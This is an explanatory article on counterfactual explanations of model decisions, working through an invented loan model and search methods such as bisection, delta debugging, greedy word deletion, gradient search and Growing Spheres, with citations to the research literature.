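# Counterfactual explanations: finding what flips a model's decision by rerunning it on changed inputs

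## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what can rerunning a model show?

A counterfactual explanation says that a model's output would have been different if its input had differed in a stated way. A model here is any program that takes an input (a loan application, a web page, a photograph) and returns an output, whether people wrote its rules or an algorithm derived them from data. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a customer who learns that a bank refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

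She learns nothing about how the bank's model works inside, but anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by running it on the same application with the income changed to £45,000. The original input is the application as she submitted it, and the counterfactual is the altered application. A factor is any part of the input that can change separately, such as income in a loan application or a word or sentence in a document. A query is one run of the model on one input. The counterfactual is valid if a query on it returns the other decision. Everything the explanation doesn't mention has to stay the same, a condition Wachter and colleagues include in their definition.

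Validity is a weak property by itself. An income of £10 million would presumably get the loan too. And nothing in the bank's statement rules out that £38,000 would have been enough, in which case the customer now has a target £7,000 too high. So people usually want the smallest change that flips the output, and minimality is how close a counterfactual comes to it. Write x for the original input, x′ for a candidate counterfactual, f(x) for the model's output on x, and d(x, x′) for the size of the change. The problem is then:

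> minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) uses this form of the condition. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, instead uses f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the output the person wants. The two forms are equivalent when the model has two possible outputs. When it has more, the second form lets the person ask about a particular output, such as one of several interest rates a lender offers.

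The rule d is the distance function, which someone has to choose because the model doesn't supply it. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), proposed methods differ mainly in this choice. Some count how many factors change, while others add up the sizes of the changes and allow many small changes. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a first choice, dividing the size of each change by how widely that factor varies in the data, then adding up the results, so that pounds and years are in comparable units.

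### A lender with two factors

An invented lender, small enough to work out by hand, will serve for most of what follows. It approves an application when

> 0.1 × income (in £ thousands) + 0.5 × years in work − 6

is at least 0. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and 4 years in work scores 3 + 2 − 6 = −1, and the lender refuses. Here are some applications she might have made instead:

| Income | Years in work | Score | Decision |
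| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £30,000 (original input) | 4 | −1 | refuse |
| £45,000 | 4 | 0.5 | approve |
| £40,000 | 4 | 0 | approve |
| £30,000 | 6 | 0 | approve |
| £35,000 | 5 | 0 | approve |

The decision boundary separates inputs that get one output from inputs that get another. For this lender it is a straight line on a chart of income against years in work, and the bottom three rows lie exactly on it. The £45,000 row is valid but overshoots the boundary by £5,000.

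Which of the bottom three changes is smallest depends on how we measure distance, even though the lender's rule stays the same. If £1,000 and one year each count as one unit, the distances are 10, 2 and 6, so two more years in work is the smallest change. If a year counts as much as £10,000, the distances are 10, 20 and 15, so the extra income is the smallest. If only the number of altered factors matters, the income change and the years change tie at one.

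There may also be no smallest change until someone fixes a unit. Suppose the lender approves someone with an income of £40,000 and 4 years, whose score is exactly 0. Any drop in income, even a fraction of a penny, would have meant refusal, so no drop is the smallest. If income is measured in whole pounds, the smallest drop is £1.

### What the searcher can see

How someone can find x′ depends on what the model returns. An applicant who tries different figures on the lender's website has label-only access, meaning that each query returns only "approve" or "refuse". She gets "refuse" at both £31,000 and £39,000, and can't tell that the second is much nearer to the boundary. She can still check any counterfactual that someone proposes to her. She can also search for one, but only by trial and error, because a refusal doesn't show which factor to change or by how much.

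If she could see the score, it would be −0.9 at £31,000 and −0.1 at £39,000. One extra query would show that each additional £1,000 adds 0.1, which suggests that the decision flips at £40,000, and another would show that an additional year adds 0.5. In a less regular model, the score might not rise steadily between £31,000 and £40,000, so she would still need to run the model at £40,000 to be sure. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) also uses scores to guide its search, first trying the factors whose change most lowers the score behind the current decision.

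Someone with access to the full model doesn't need to query it in this example. The applicant is 1 point short and each £1,000 of income adds 0.1 points, so she needs £10,000 more income. Nobody can work this out by eye for a neural network, but someone with the full model can compute its gradient (the rate at which the score changes as each factor changes) and follow it towards the decision boundary. Verma and colleagues note that exact solvers can find counterfactuals quickly and with guarantees for models built from linear pieces.

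The title of the 2017 paper, "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box", is a little misleading. The customer doesn't see inside the model, but the search that Wachter and colleagues ran, which penalises an x′ for missing the target output, uses the network's gradients, so whoever runs it needs much more than labels. They suggest that companies could compute counterfactuals themselves when they make a decision, or could open an "auditing API" through which individuals or outside auditors request counterfactuals and perhaps compute their own. People can check the company's answer only if they can run the queries themselves.

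### A rerun is an experiment

Suppose the lender's model returns "refuse" at £30,000 and "approve" at £40,000, with 4 years in work both times. Only one number differed between the two runs of the same program, so that number changed the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that this causal claim is unusually easy to establish, because we can observe the counterfactual directly. By contrast, nobody can rerun an applicant's last five years with a better salary, or have a loan officer judge her file again with no memory of the first time.

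Rerunning the model on changed inputs tests only the model. It doesn't show that people who earn £40,000 are more likely to repay. It also doesn't show what will happen if the applicant starts earning more, because a raise that comes with a change of career may alter other entries on the form.

Even the narrow claim depends on some conditions. The rerun has to use the version of the model that made the decision. Because companies replace their models, Wachter and colleagues want the counterfactual computed when the decision is made or a copy of the model archived. The model also has to return the same output each time it gets the same input, or a flip may be due to chance. Finally, the rerun has to go through the whole system. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a lender that estimates the probability of default and then weighs it against the interest rate, so a risky applicant may still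 get credit if the rate is high. Rerunning only the part that estimates default could show a change in the prediction even when the lender's decision would stay the same.

Given this, a verified flip is a fact about the model's behaviour and needs no error bars. It doesn't show that no smaller change would flip the decision, because nobody has tested most of the smaller changes.

LIME, a popular explanation method described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also works by rerunning the model. It deletes a random selection of words from the original input, or greys out random patches of an image, and records the model's output. It repeats this many times (5,000 in one of the paper's timing examples), then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to samples that stay close to the original. It presents the formula's few largest coefficients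 as the explanation.

LIME's reruns give the model's actual outputs, but the formula fitted to them is an estimate and can be wrong for several reasons. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines one, the statistical uncertainty from random sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though one can measure how well the formula fits the samples. The size of the neighbourhood sampled also matters. Someone with label-only access to the invented lender who samples incomes from £25,000 to £34,000 and 3 to 5 years in work gets "refuse" every time, so the fitted formula is flat, as if neither factor had any influence.

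Wachter and colleagues use a model of a single variable to show how misleading local linear approximations can be. They fitted straight lines around the same point over ranges of different widths, and some sloped up while others sloped down. They then used the lines to estimate what value of the variable would bring the score to −10 or below. One line gave −2.5, where the real score is 91.5. Another gave a value near 0.9, which is a local peak. Two more implied that the score was always 0. The counterfactual was 2.15. They add that the two methods have different uses, and that a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the local slope.

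Even exact weights, free of sampling error and bad fit, can leave a decision unexplained. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a system with three yes-or-no factors, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all switched on. Its score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, which equals 22, and its decision is positive if the score is at least 1. They compute Shapley values, which credit each factor with the change it makes to the score, averaged over every order in which the factors could be switched on. The values are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ looks the most important. But switching A₃ off lowers the score only to 2, so the decision stays positive. A₃ never affects the decision, whatever the values of the other two factors, and the decision flips only when A₁ and A₂ are both switched off.

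Computing the Shapley values for the decision instead of the score gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly drops A₃. But a second system, whose score is A₁ × A₂, has the same values, and in that system switching off either factor is enough to flip the decision. An applicant who saw only these values couldn't tell whether she had to change one factor or both, although she could find out with two queries to the model.

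So a fitted formula is a good way to come up with candidate counterfactuals, and running the model once more on each candidate shows whether it is valid.

### Where the idea came from

Philosophers had been analysing counterfactual statements for decades (David Lewis published on them in 1973) before anyone used them to explain classifiers. Martens and Provost's 2011 working paper, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, addressed how to explain the way software sorts text. The journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, is about advertisers who don't want their advertisements to appear on objectionable web pages. The classifiers that sort these pages use vocabularies of tens of thousands to millions of words, so listing every word's weight doesn't help a manager whose customer wants to know why the system blocked a particular page.

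Martens and Provost define an explanation as a set of words such that removing all of them changes the classification, but removing only some of them doesn't. For one page that the classifier had marked as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which would explain "welcome". Martens and Provost call such a set minimal because it contains no spare words. It isn't necessarily the smallest, since some other set of three words might also change the page's classification. The definition refers only to labels, but the search they propose uses scores.

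Wachter and colleagues called this the closest earlier work in machine learning, but they thought it was limited to documents because it only deleted words, and they didn't see how to extend the search to a quantity like income. Provost and his later co-authors disagreed. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' version, "removing" a factor means setting it to a value fixed beforehand, such as the population average. This extends the method to quantities, but it can miss changes that would flip the decision. Suppose the average income is £38,000. Setting the applicant's income to that leaves her score at −0.2, so she is still refused. Under this definition, income alone doesn't explain the refusal, even though an income of £40,000 would have got her the loan.

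*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), by a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, starts from what people and courts want when they ask a human to explain a decision. One of the questions the group settled on was whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. For an answer to be trustworthy, it needs what they call local counterfactual faithfulness, meaning that what it implies about similar cases matches what the system does with them. If a bank tells someone that income decided her case and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect a different result. Rerunning a loan application with only the race changed can show whether race affected the decision, without anyone seeing the system's internals. A company can therefore answer the question without revealing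 its trade secrets.

They also argued for treating the explanation system as separate from the AI system. It takes the same input and produces a readable rule that makes its own predictions. The explanation is faithful if the rule and the AI system agree on the input and on small variations of it. Because agreement can be counted, a regulator could require faithful explanations in a certain share of cases or only in certain contexts, and other firms could build the explanation system.

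A rule can match a model on every small change to an input and still be worthless as an explanation. For example, the rule "always refuse" agrees with the invented lender on every slightly altered version of the £30,000 applicant's application. Agreement doesn't mean much unless the variations reach as far as the decision boundary.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues were optimistic that such explanations were feasible, partly because, they said, developers train AI systems to have fairly simple decision boundaries, so that tiny changes to the input don't change the output erratically. That premise was already doubtful when they wrote. Wachter and colleagues discuss image classifiers that change their answer after alterations a person can barely see.

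The practical difficulties that Doshi-Velez and colleagues list have held up better. Rerunning a model with one factor changed requires that factor to be a separate input. A camera image has no field for gender, so testing its effect on a face-recognition system would require a second face that differs only in gender. If nobody recorded age when the system was built, it is hard to check later whether other inputs stand in for it. A decision also can't be rerun if the system didn't store its inputs, so designers have to plan for explanation from the start. All this takes staff time and computing power, which is a greater burden for small companies. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought the effort worthwhile for a system that approves loans but absurd for a toaster that judges when the bread is done. They concluded that AI systems should, for now, have to provide explanations wherever the law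 would require them from a person, but acknowledged that there was little data on what this would cost.

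## How does binary search find the value or the factors that flip a decision?

Binary search starts from two inputs with different outputs and repeatedly halves the range between them to find where the output flips. It needs only labels, so it suits the applicant who can try figures on the lender's website but never sees a score.

### One numerical factor

Suppose the invented lender refuses her at £30,000 and would approve her at £60,000, with 4 years in work both times. The decision flips somewhere in between. She runs the model at the midpoint, £45,000, and gets "approve", so there must be a flip between £30,000 and £45,000, and she drops the upper half. If she had got "refuse", she would have dropped the lower half. She carries on until the interval is no wider than her tolerance, the error she is willing to accept. With a tolerance of £250, the search goes like this:

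| Query | Income | Decision | Interval that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £45,000 | approve | £30,000 to £45,000 |
| 2 | £37,500 | refuse | £37,500 to £45,000 |
| 3 | £41,250 | approve | £37,500 to £41,250 |
| 4 | £39,375 | refuse | £39,375 to £41,250 |
| 5 | £40,312.50 | approve | £39,375 to £40,312.50 |
| 6 | £39,843.75 | refuse | £39,843.75 to £40,312.50 |
| 7 | £40,078.13 | approve | £39,843.75 to £40,078.13 |

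The true threshold, £40,000, lies inside the last interval. Since every query halves the interval, the number of queries is

> log₂(range / tolerance), rounded up

Here the range is £30,000, so the ratio is 120, its logarithm is about 6.9, and she needs 7 queries. Trying every £250 step between the two ends would take 119. With a tolerance of £1, binary search still needs only 15 queries, while the scan needs 29,999.

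The upper end of the last interval, £40,078.13, is the figure to report because the lender approved it. The lender would refuse the midpoint, £39,960.94, even though it looks like a better estimate of the threshold.

If she doesn't know an income that would be approved, she can try raising hers by £1,000 and keep doubling the increase, which gives £31,000, £32,000, £34,000, £38,000 and £46,000. The lender approves the last of these, so there is a flip between £38,000 and £46,000. Five halvings narrow that range to £250, bringing the total to ten queries.

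The search relies on every answer being right. If the model had returned "refuse" at £45,000 by chance, she would have made the other six queries between £45,000 and £60,000. A model whose outputs vary therefore has to be run several times at each step.

Binary search also relies on the decision flipping only once in the range. Suppose the model also approves incomes from £33,000 to £36,000, perhaps because it learned from a batch of borrowers in that band who happened to repay. None of the seven queries falls in the band, so the model gives the same seven answers and the search still returns £40,078.13. That is a valid counterfactual, but an income of £33,000 would have been enough.

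The doubling search would have hit this band at £34,000, but only by luck, and it would miss a band from £34,500 to £37,500. A scan in equal steps always hits any band at least as wide as the step. Scanning in steps of £3,000 takes at most 9 queries, and she can then bisect the first gap where the decision flips. If she knows that more income never counts against an applicant, she can skip the scan.

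Bisection also works when several numbers change together. Suppose the lender approved someone with £50,000 and 8 years in work. The search can test points on the straight line between the two applications, changing both of the applicant's numbers by the same fraction of the gap. The lender approves the halfway point, £40,000 and 6 years. It also approves the point a quarter of the way along, £35,000 and 5 years, where the score is exactly 0, but it refuses every point before that. The search therefore closes in on £35,000 and 5 years.

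If a model gives consistent answers, bisecting the line between two inputs with different outputs always finds a crossing of the decision boundary, but not necessarily the nearest one. Which crossing the applicant finds depends on whose application she searches towards. If £1,000 counts as much as one year, two more years in work with no extra income would have been a much smaller change than the one she found.

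### Many factors

Many factors have no midpoint, such as whether someone rents or owns a home, or whether a word appears in a document. A searcher can still change some factors and leave the others alone. This requires a reference value for each factor, which replaces its original value. For a word, the reference value is usually absence.

Suppose a model refuses an application with 16 factors, and only one of them flips the decision to approval when replaced with its reference value. The searcher first replaces factors 1 to 8 together. If the decision flips, the decisive factor is among those eight, and otherwise it is among factors 9 to 16. Each further query halves the candidates, to four, then two, then one, so four queries are enough to identify the factor. If it is number 16, the searcher has found it only by elimination and needs a fifth query, replacing it alone, to confirm it.

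Now suppose that factors 3 and 12 both have to change. Replacing factors 1 to 8 doesn't flip the decision, because factor 12 keeps its old value, and replacing 9 to 16 doesn't either, because factor 3 keeps its old value. Replacing all 16 does flip it, but binary search has no half to continue with. Trying every pair takes up to 120 queries. If the number of factors that must change together is unknown, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible subsets.

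### Delta debugging

Programmers face the same problem when they look for the part of a long input that crashes a program. They had long halved the input by hand. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this with an algorithm called ddmin, which also works when neither half crashes the program on its own. Developers use ddmin widely, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024).

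The algorithm starts from a run that works, a run that fails, and a list of changes that turn the first into the second. It looks for a small set of those changes that still produces the failure. For a counterfactual, the run that works is the original input, each change replaces one factor, and the "failure" is the flip. The algorithm keeps a current set of changes that is known to flip the output, starting with all of them, and a number of groups, starting with two. It then repeats these steps:

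1. Split the current set into groups of about equal size and apply each group alone. If one flips the output, keep only that group and go back to two groups.
2. If none does, apply everything except one group, for each group in turn. If the output still flips, discard the group that was left out, and keep the other groups as they are.
3. If that fails too, double the number of groups, up to one change per group.
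4. If every group is already a single change, stop.

Step 2 is what rescues the search when the decisive factors are in different halves. Here is the search for factors 3 and 12 among 16, assuming that any set containing both flips the decision and that the searcher stores every answer:

| What the searcher applies | New queries | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each half alone | 2 | no flip |
| Each of four groups of four alone | 4 | no flip |
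| All but 1–4, then all but 5–8 | 2 | flips without 5–8, so 12 changes remain |
| The remaining set without 9–12, then without 13–16 | 2 | flips without 13–16, so 8 remain |
| Each of four pairs alone | 4 | no flip |
| The remaining set without 1–2, then without 9–10 | 2 | flips both times, so 3, 4, 11 and 12 remain |
| Each of these four alone | 4 | no flip |
| The remaining set without 3, then without 4, then without 11 | 3 | flips without 4 and without 11, so 3 and 12 remain |

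That makes 23 queries, far fewer than the number of pairs. If the decisive factors were the neighbouring factors 3 and 4, the search would take only 6, because factors 1 to 8 would flip the decision immediately, then 1 to 4, then 3 and 4. Listing related factors next to each other can therefore reduce the number of queries.

In the best case, one of the n changes flips the output on its own, and so does every set that contains it. Zeller and Hildebrandt prove that ddmin then halves the set each time and needs at most 2 log₂ n runs, which is 8 for 16 factors. This is twice the count for simple halving because ddmin also runs the second half when the first doesn't flip the output, instead of assuming that the second half will.

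In the worst case, the algorithm needs n² + 3n runs for n factors, or 304 runs for 16. No group flips the output until each group holds a single change, and getting to that point takes at most 2n + n + n/2 + …, or 4n runs. The algorithm then discards one change at a time, and the change it can discard is always the last one it tries leaving out, which adds n² − n runs. About half of these added runs repeat earlier tests of single changes, so storing the answers avoids them.

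In Zeller and Hildebrandt's worked example, three of eight changes are needed (numbers 1, 7 and 8). They count 19 different tests, but two repeat earlier ones (changes 5 to 8 together, and 7 with 8), so only 17 are different.

Wang (2013), in *Analysis of Lithium's algorithm*, complains about the wide gap between 2 log₂ n and n² + 3n. He prefers an analysis by Jesse Ruderman, who wrote a similar tool, because it identifies the inputs that such algorithms shrink fastest. In these inputs, the relevant parts sit close together, and adding more material never makes the failure go away. Wang thinks most inputs in practice are like this.

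The experiments in the 2002 paper are spread across this range. Printing an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and ddmin reduced the page to one line in 57 tests. A 755-character C program crashed a compiler, and ddmin cut it to 188 characters in two tests but needed another 731 to reach the final 77. In the worst example, ddmin cut an input for flex, a text-processing tool, from a million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, then took over 10,000 more tests to remove one more character.

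The flex search was slow because nearly everything left in the input mattered. Showing that none of k remaining changes can be removed requires leaving out each one in turn, which takes at least k queries. ddmin is therefore a good way to find short explanations, but long ones take many queries.

Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier manuscript of the paper, shows that if every run gives one of two outputs, a different search needs fewer runs, at most log₂ n. This search also bisects along a line, but each step changes how many factors are replaced instead of changing a number. In the example with factors 3 and 12, replacing factors 1 to 8 gives "refuse". The searcher leaves those eight replaced and also replaces 9 to 12, which gives "approve". Replacing 1 to 10 gives "refuse", and so does replacing 1 to 11. After these four queries, she knows that replacing factor 12 flips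 the decision once the first 11 have been replaced.

This isn't much use to an applicant by itself, since she would have to change 12 things. But she can keep factor 12 replaced and bisect again over the first 11. Four more queries identify factor 3, and a ninth confirms that changing 3 and 12 together is enough. The search takes nine queries instead of 23, but this saving depends on extra changes never undoing a flip. ddmin guarantees something about its result even when they do.

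### What ddmin guarantees

Zeller and Hildebrandt's algorithm returns a 1-minimal set of changes, which means that leaving out any single change makes the flip disappear. This is weaker than requiring the smallest set that flips the output, and weaker than Martens and Provost's condition that no smaller subset of the changes flips it. Checking their condition for a set of k changes takes 2ᵏ − 2 queries if the searcher can only see the model's outputs, so Zeller and Hildebrandt settle for 1-minimality.

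A 1-minimal set can be larger than the smallest set that flips the decision. Suppose that replacing factor 9 alone would flip the decision, and so would replacing factors 3 and 4 together. The algorithm first replaces factors 1 to 8, gets a flip, and discards 9 to 16 without testing them, so it reports 3 and 4.

Zeller and Hildebrandt found something similar with the compiler crash. Switching on all 31 of the compiler's optimisation options prevented the crash, and they used ddmin to find out which option was responsible. After 7 tests it returned -ffast-math, which was a poor remedy because it can change what the compiled program does. They took that option off the list and searched again, and after another 7 tests ddmin returned a different option that also prevented the crash. The compiler still crashed with the other 29 switched on. If they had stopped after the first search, they would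 have had a correct answer but wouldn't have known there was a better one.

A 1-minimal set can also contain unnecessary changes that can only be dropped together. For example, a lender might approve applicants from a certain postcode area, but refuse any form on which the postcode doesn't match the telephone code or the employer doesn't match the employer's address. An applicant from elsewhere replaces all four entries, listed in the order postcode, employer, telephone code, employer's address, and the lender approves. Leaving out any one replacement creates a mismatch, so the lender refuses. But a new postcode and telephone code are enough, so she could have left her employer and its address unchanged.

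With the changes in this order, ddmin tests both halves, the four single changes and the four sets of three. All ten runs give "refuse", so ddmin returns all four changes. If the telephone code came second on the list, ddmin would find the pair on its first query.

The size of the result also depends on what counts as a flip. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to the document formatter nroff. They reduced one crashing input from 1,000 characters to 2 when any crash counted, but only to 60 when the program had to crash at the same point in its code as in the original crash. Similarly, when a model has more than two outputs, a change that leads to some other output can be much smaller than one that leads to the output the person wants.

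### Removing words greedily

Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC, starts with no deletions and adds one word at a time to the set it deletes, rather than starting with every change and discarding what isn't needed. It first deletes each word of the document alone and records the class and the score. Any word whose deletion changes the class is an explanation. Among the rest, the algorithm takes the word whose deletion moved the score furthest towards the other class and tries deleting it together with each of the other words. It then extends whichever set has moved the score furthest so far, even if that set comes from an earlier round. It skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found.

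The score greatly reduces the number of queries needed. For a page with 100 different words and an explanation of six, the search takes 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 + 95 = 585 queries if it never has to go back to an earlier set. Trying every set of six words on the same page would take about 1.2 billion. Martens and Provost suggest trying all combinations only for very short texts, such as search queries or Twitter posts.

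If the model is linear, no explanation is smaller than the first one the algorithm finds. Deleting a given word from the input lowers a linear model's score by the same amount regardless of which other words are missing, so deleting the words with the largest contributions first reaches the threshold with the fewest deletions.

No such guarantee holds for other models. In the three-factor system from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, whose score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, switching off A₃ lowers the score from 22 to 2, while switching off A₁ or A₂ lowers it only to 11. The search therefore picks A₃ first, although A₃ never affects the decision. It then switches off A₁ or A₂, which leaves the score at 1, just enough for a positive decision. Switching off the remaining factor flips the decision. The resulting explanation contains all three factors, although switching off A₁ and A₂ would be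 enough to flip the decision.

Martens and Provost propose a clean-up step that tries to drop words from each explanation, and here it would remove A₃. In their experiments, they never saw a case that needed this step. They also tried replacing several words of an explanation with fewer other words from the page, with a cap of 5,000 combinations. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word each, and could take two hours for a single explanation, so they left it out of their main results. These findings are decent evidence that greedy search works well on their documents, although the capped search could have missed smaller sets.

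SEDC is the natural choice if the score is available and the explanation is short. If only the label is available, SEDC can't rank the words, but ddmin still works. A score-based search can also get stuck when two words matter only as a pair, because deleting either one alone may not change the score.

### How reference values change the answer

Every search over groups of factors depends on what the searcher puts in place of the original values. The two-factor lender shows how much. The applicant has £30,000 and 4 years in work, and the searcher replaces one or both with reference values:

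| Reference values | Income alone | Years alone | Both | Factors reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £38,000, 5 years | refuse | refuse | approve | income and years together |
| £50,000, 5 years | approve | refuse | approve | income |
| £32,000, 9 years | refuse | approve | approve | years |
| £0, 0 years | refuse | refuse | refuse | none |

The lender and the applicant are the same in every row. If the top row holds the averages for all applicants and the second row holds the averages for approved applicants, two people searching honestly could give her different explanations. A report that says only "income decided your case" is therefore incomplete, and should also give the value that replaced her income.

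Explanation methods that estimate Shapley values also require this choice. SHAP, the best-known of them, fills in the factors it leaves out with values from a set of "background" examples. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) offers several ways to choose these examples, including generating them from counterfactuals.

Deleting words avoids the problem when the question is why a classifier marked a page, because documents ordinarily lack some words and a missing word has a count of zero. Martens and Provost set aside the question of why the classifier didn't mark some other page, because the answer is often just that the page had none of the countless combinations of words that would have been enough, and deleting words can't add them.

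For numerical factors, bisection can then remove some of the unnecessary change. With the second row's reference values, the group search finds that an income of £50,000 flips the decision, which is £10,000 more than necessary. Seven more queries between £30,000 and £50,000 bring the income target to within £250 of the threshold. With the top row's values, the applicant can bisect the line from her own application to £38,000 and 5 years in work, and the decision flips at about £36,150 and 4.8 years. These changes are smaller than the ones to the reference values, but she would still have to change both factors, when raising her income to £40,000 alone would have been enough.

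## How are changes to several factors searched at once?

Bisection and group searches both depend on values the searcher picks beforehand. Other methods work out the new values themselves and can change any number of factors at once, but they differ a lot in what they need from the model.

### Following the gradient

Wachter and colleagues combine the two aims of the search, flipping the output and changing little, into one expression to minimise:

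> λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate and y′ is the score the searcher wants. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and the second is the size of the change. The number λ sets how much a miss costs compared with a change. If λ is tiny, the cheapest option is to leave the application alone, so the searcher raises it in stages:

1. Start from a random x′.
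2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression and move x′ a small step in the direction that lowers it. Repeat until it stops falling.
3. If the score is still too far from y′, raise λ and go back to step 2.
4. Do all this again from other random starting points and keep the best result.

This search works much like training a neural network, except that it adjusts the input instead of the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the model seemed to work equally well for the search.

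Suppose the target for the invented lender is a score of 0, just enough for approval, and £1,000 and one year each count as one unit. The applicant starts at £30,000 and 4 years, with a score of −1. The best x′ for each λ is:

| λ | Change | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | −1 | refuse |
| 2 | 1 more year | −0.5 | refuse |
| 10 | 1.8 more years | −0.1 | refuse |
| 100 | 1.98 more years | −0.01 | refuse |

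The score always falls short of the target by 1/λ, because very close to the target a further change adds more distance from the original input than it removes in penalty. The lender therefore refuses the result, however high λ is. Aiming slightly past the boundary fixes this. With a target of 0.05 and λ = 100, the search gives 2.08 more years and a score of 0.04, which the lender approves.

Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give women in a diabetes dataset a risk score of 0.5, but the changes they report give 0.51. If a clinic counted 0.5 and above as high risk, a woman who started at 0.7 would still be in the high-risk group after those changes.

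Step 4 restarts the search because it can get stuck in a local minimum. Suppose the lender's score rose to −0.2 at £34,000, dipped, and then rose again to reach 0 at £40,000. A search over income that starts at £30,000 would stop near £34,000, since a small step either way makes the result worse. Raising λ doesn't help, because it also increases the penalty for crossing the dip. A search that starts at £45,000 would end up near £40,000. Different starts can also lead to different counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues suggest offering as a set. DiCE, a later method, includes variety in the expression it minimises.

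Written out, the distance function that Wachter and colleagues recommend is

> d(x, x′) = sum over factors of |change in the factor| / MAD of the factor

where MAD is the median absolute deviation. For income, this means taking each person's distance from the median income and then the median of those distances. A few millionaires in the data hardly affect it. Adding up plain sizes, instead of squares, tends to concentrate the change in a few factors. For the lender, the smallest change under squared distance is £385 and 1.92 years, which is harder to explain to anyone than two more years.

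Wachter and colleagues show how the choice of distance affects the result, using a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. To get this student an average prediction, the search with unweighted squared distance raised the grade average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the recommended distance, it kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

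Categories are harder to search, because gradient steps need a factor that can change a little at a time. The law school data record race as 0 or 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. This works for one factor, but ten yes-or-no factors would need 1,024 runs. Categories can also make the recommended distance impossible to calculate. If more than half the people in the data rent their homes, the MAD of a rent-or-own factor is 0, and the formula divides by it.

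Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021) tested this method on six datasets while developing a rival, *CounterNet*. Every counterfactual was valid on the three datasets with mostly numerical factors, but only 76%, 80% and 91% were valid on the three with more categorical factors. The method also didn't always concentrate its changes in a few factors. On a dataset of homeowners applying for credit, it changed almost 22 of 23 factors on average, many of them probably by tiny amounts, since gradient steps rarely return a factor to its exact original value.

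The method doesn't work when the model returns only labels. The penalty is then the same for every refused application, so it gives no direction to move in. Only the distance term has a slope, and following it leads back to the original input, even if the search starts from an approved application. Models built from decision trees cause a similar problem when they return scores, because the scores change in jumps. If the score is smooth, someone can estimate the gradient by changing each factor slightly in turn. With only labels, they can train a surrogate model to imitate the original and follow the surrogate's gradient instead.

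### Sampling in growing spheres

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, had in mind someone like a physician with a diagnostic tool, who knows neither how the model works nor which patients' data went into it. Their method, Growing Spheres, needs only labels. It assumes that the factors are numbers on the same scale, and works like this:

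1. Choose a radius, draw a fixed number of random inputs within that distance of the original input, and query them all.
2. If any of them flips the output, halve the radius and draw again. Carry on until no input in the ball flips it.
3. Draw the same number of inputs from the layer just outside the ball. If none flips the output, move out to the next layer, and so on.
4. Once a layer contains a flip, take the flipped input nearest to the original.
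5. Restore the factor with the smallest change to its original value and query the result. If the output is still flipped, restore the factor with the next smallest change. Stop when a restoration undoes the flip, and return the last input that was still flipped.

The printed pseudocode contains an error that anyone who copies it will reproduce. It moves outwards once before drawing the first layer, so if the ball's final radius is r, the search never samples between r and 2r. If the search has halved the radius at least once, it found a flip within 2r but none within r, so the layer it skips is the one that contained the last known flip.

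Step 4 returns an input that the searcher has already queried, so the result is always valid, but if the model never gives the other output, the layers grow forever. Step 5 is cruder and can report more changes than necessary. Suppose the nearest flip in the sample is an income of £30,500 with 5.95 years in work, which scores 0.025. If £1,000 and one year each count as one unit, income has the smaller change, so the search restores it to £30,000. The score falls to −0.025 and the lender refuses. The search therefore reports both changes, although 6 years in work with no extra income would have been enough.

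The search also stops at that point without testing any other factor. If the form had asked for the number of letters in her surname and the sampled input had one more letter, the explanation would include a longer surname, even though the lender ignores surname length. Running ddmin on the changed factors would remove that change.

Laugel and colleagues tried the method on a model that used 58 factors to predict whether articles on the news site Mashable would get more than 1,400 shares. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and so has no useful gradient. It predicted that "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders" would be unpopular. The prediction flipped if the least-shared article it referred to had 2,016 more shares and a measure of its keywords' popularity rose by 913. For 80% of the articles tested, the explanation changed at most 9 factors, and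 it never changed more than 17.

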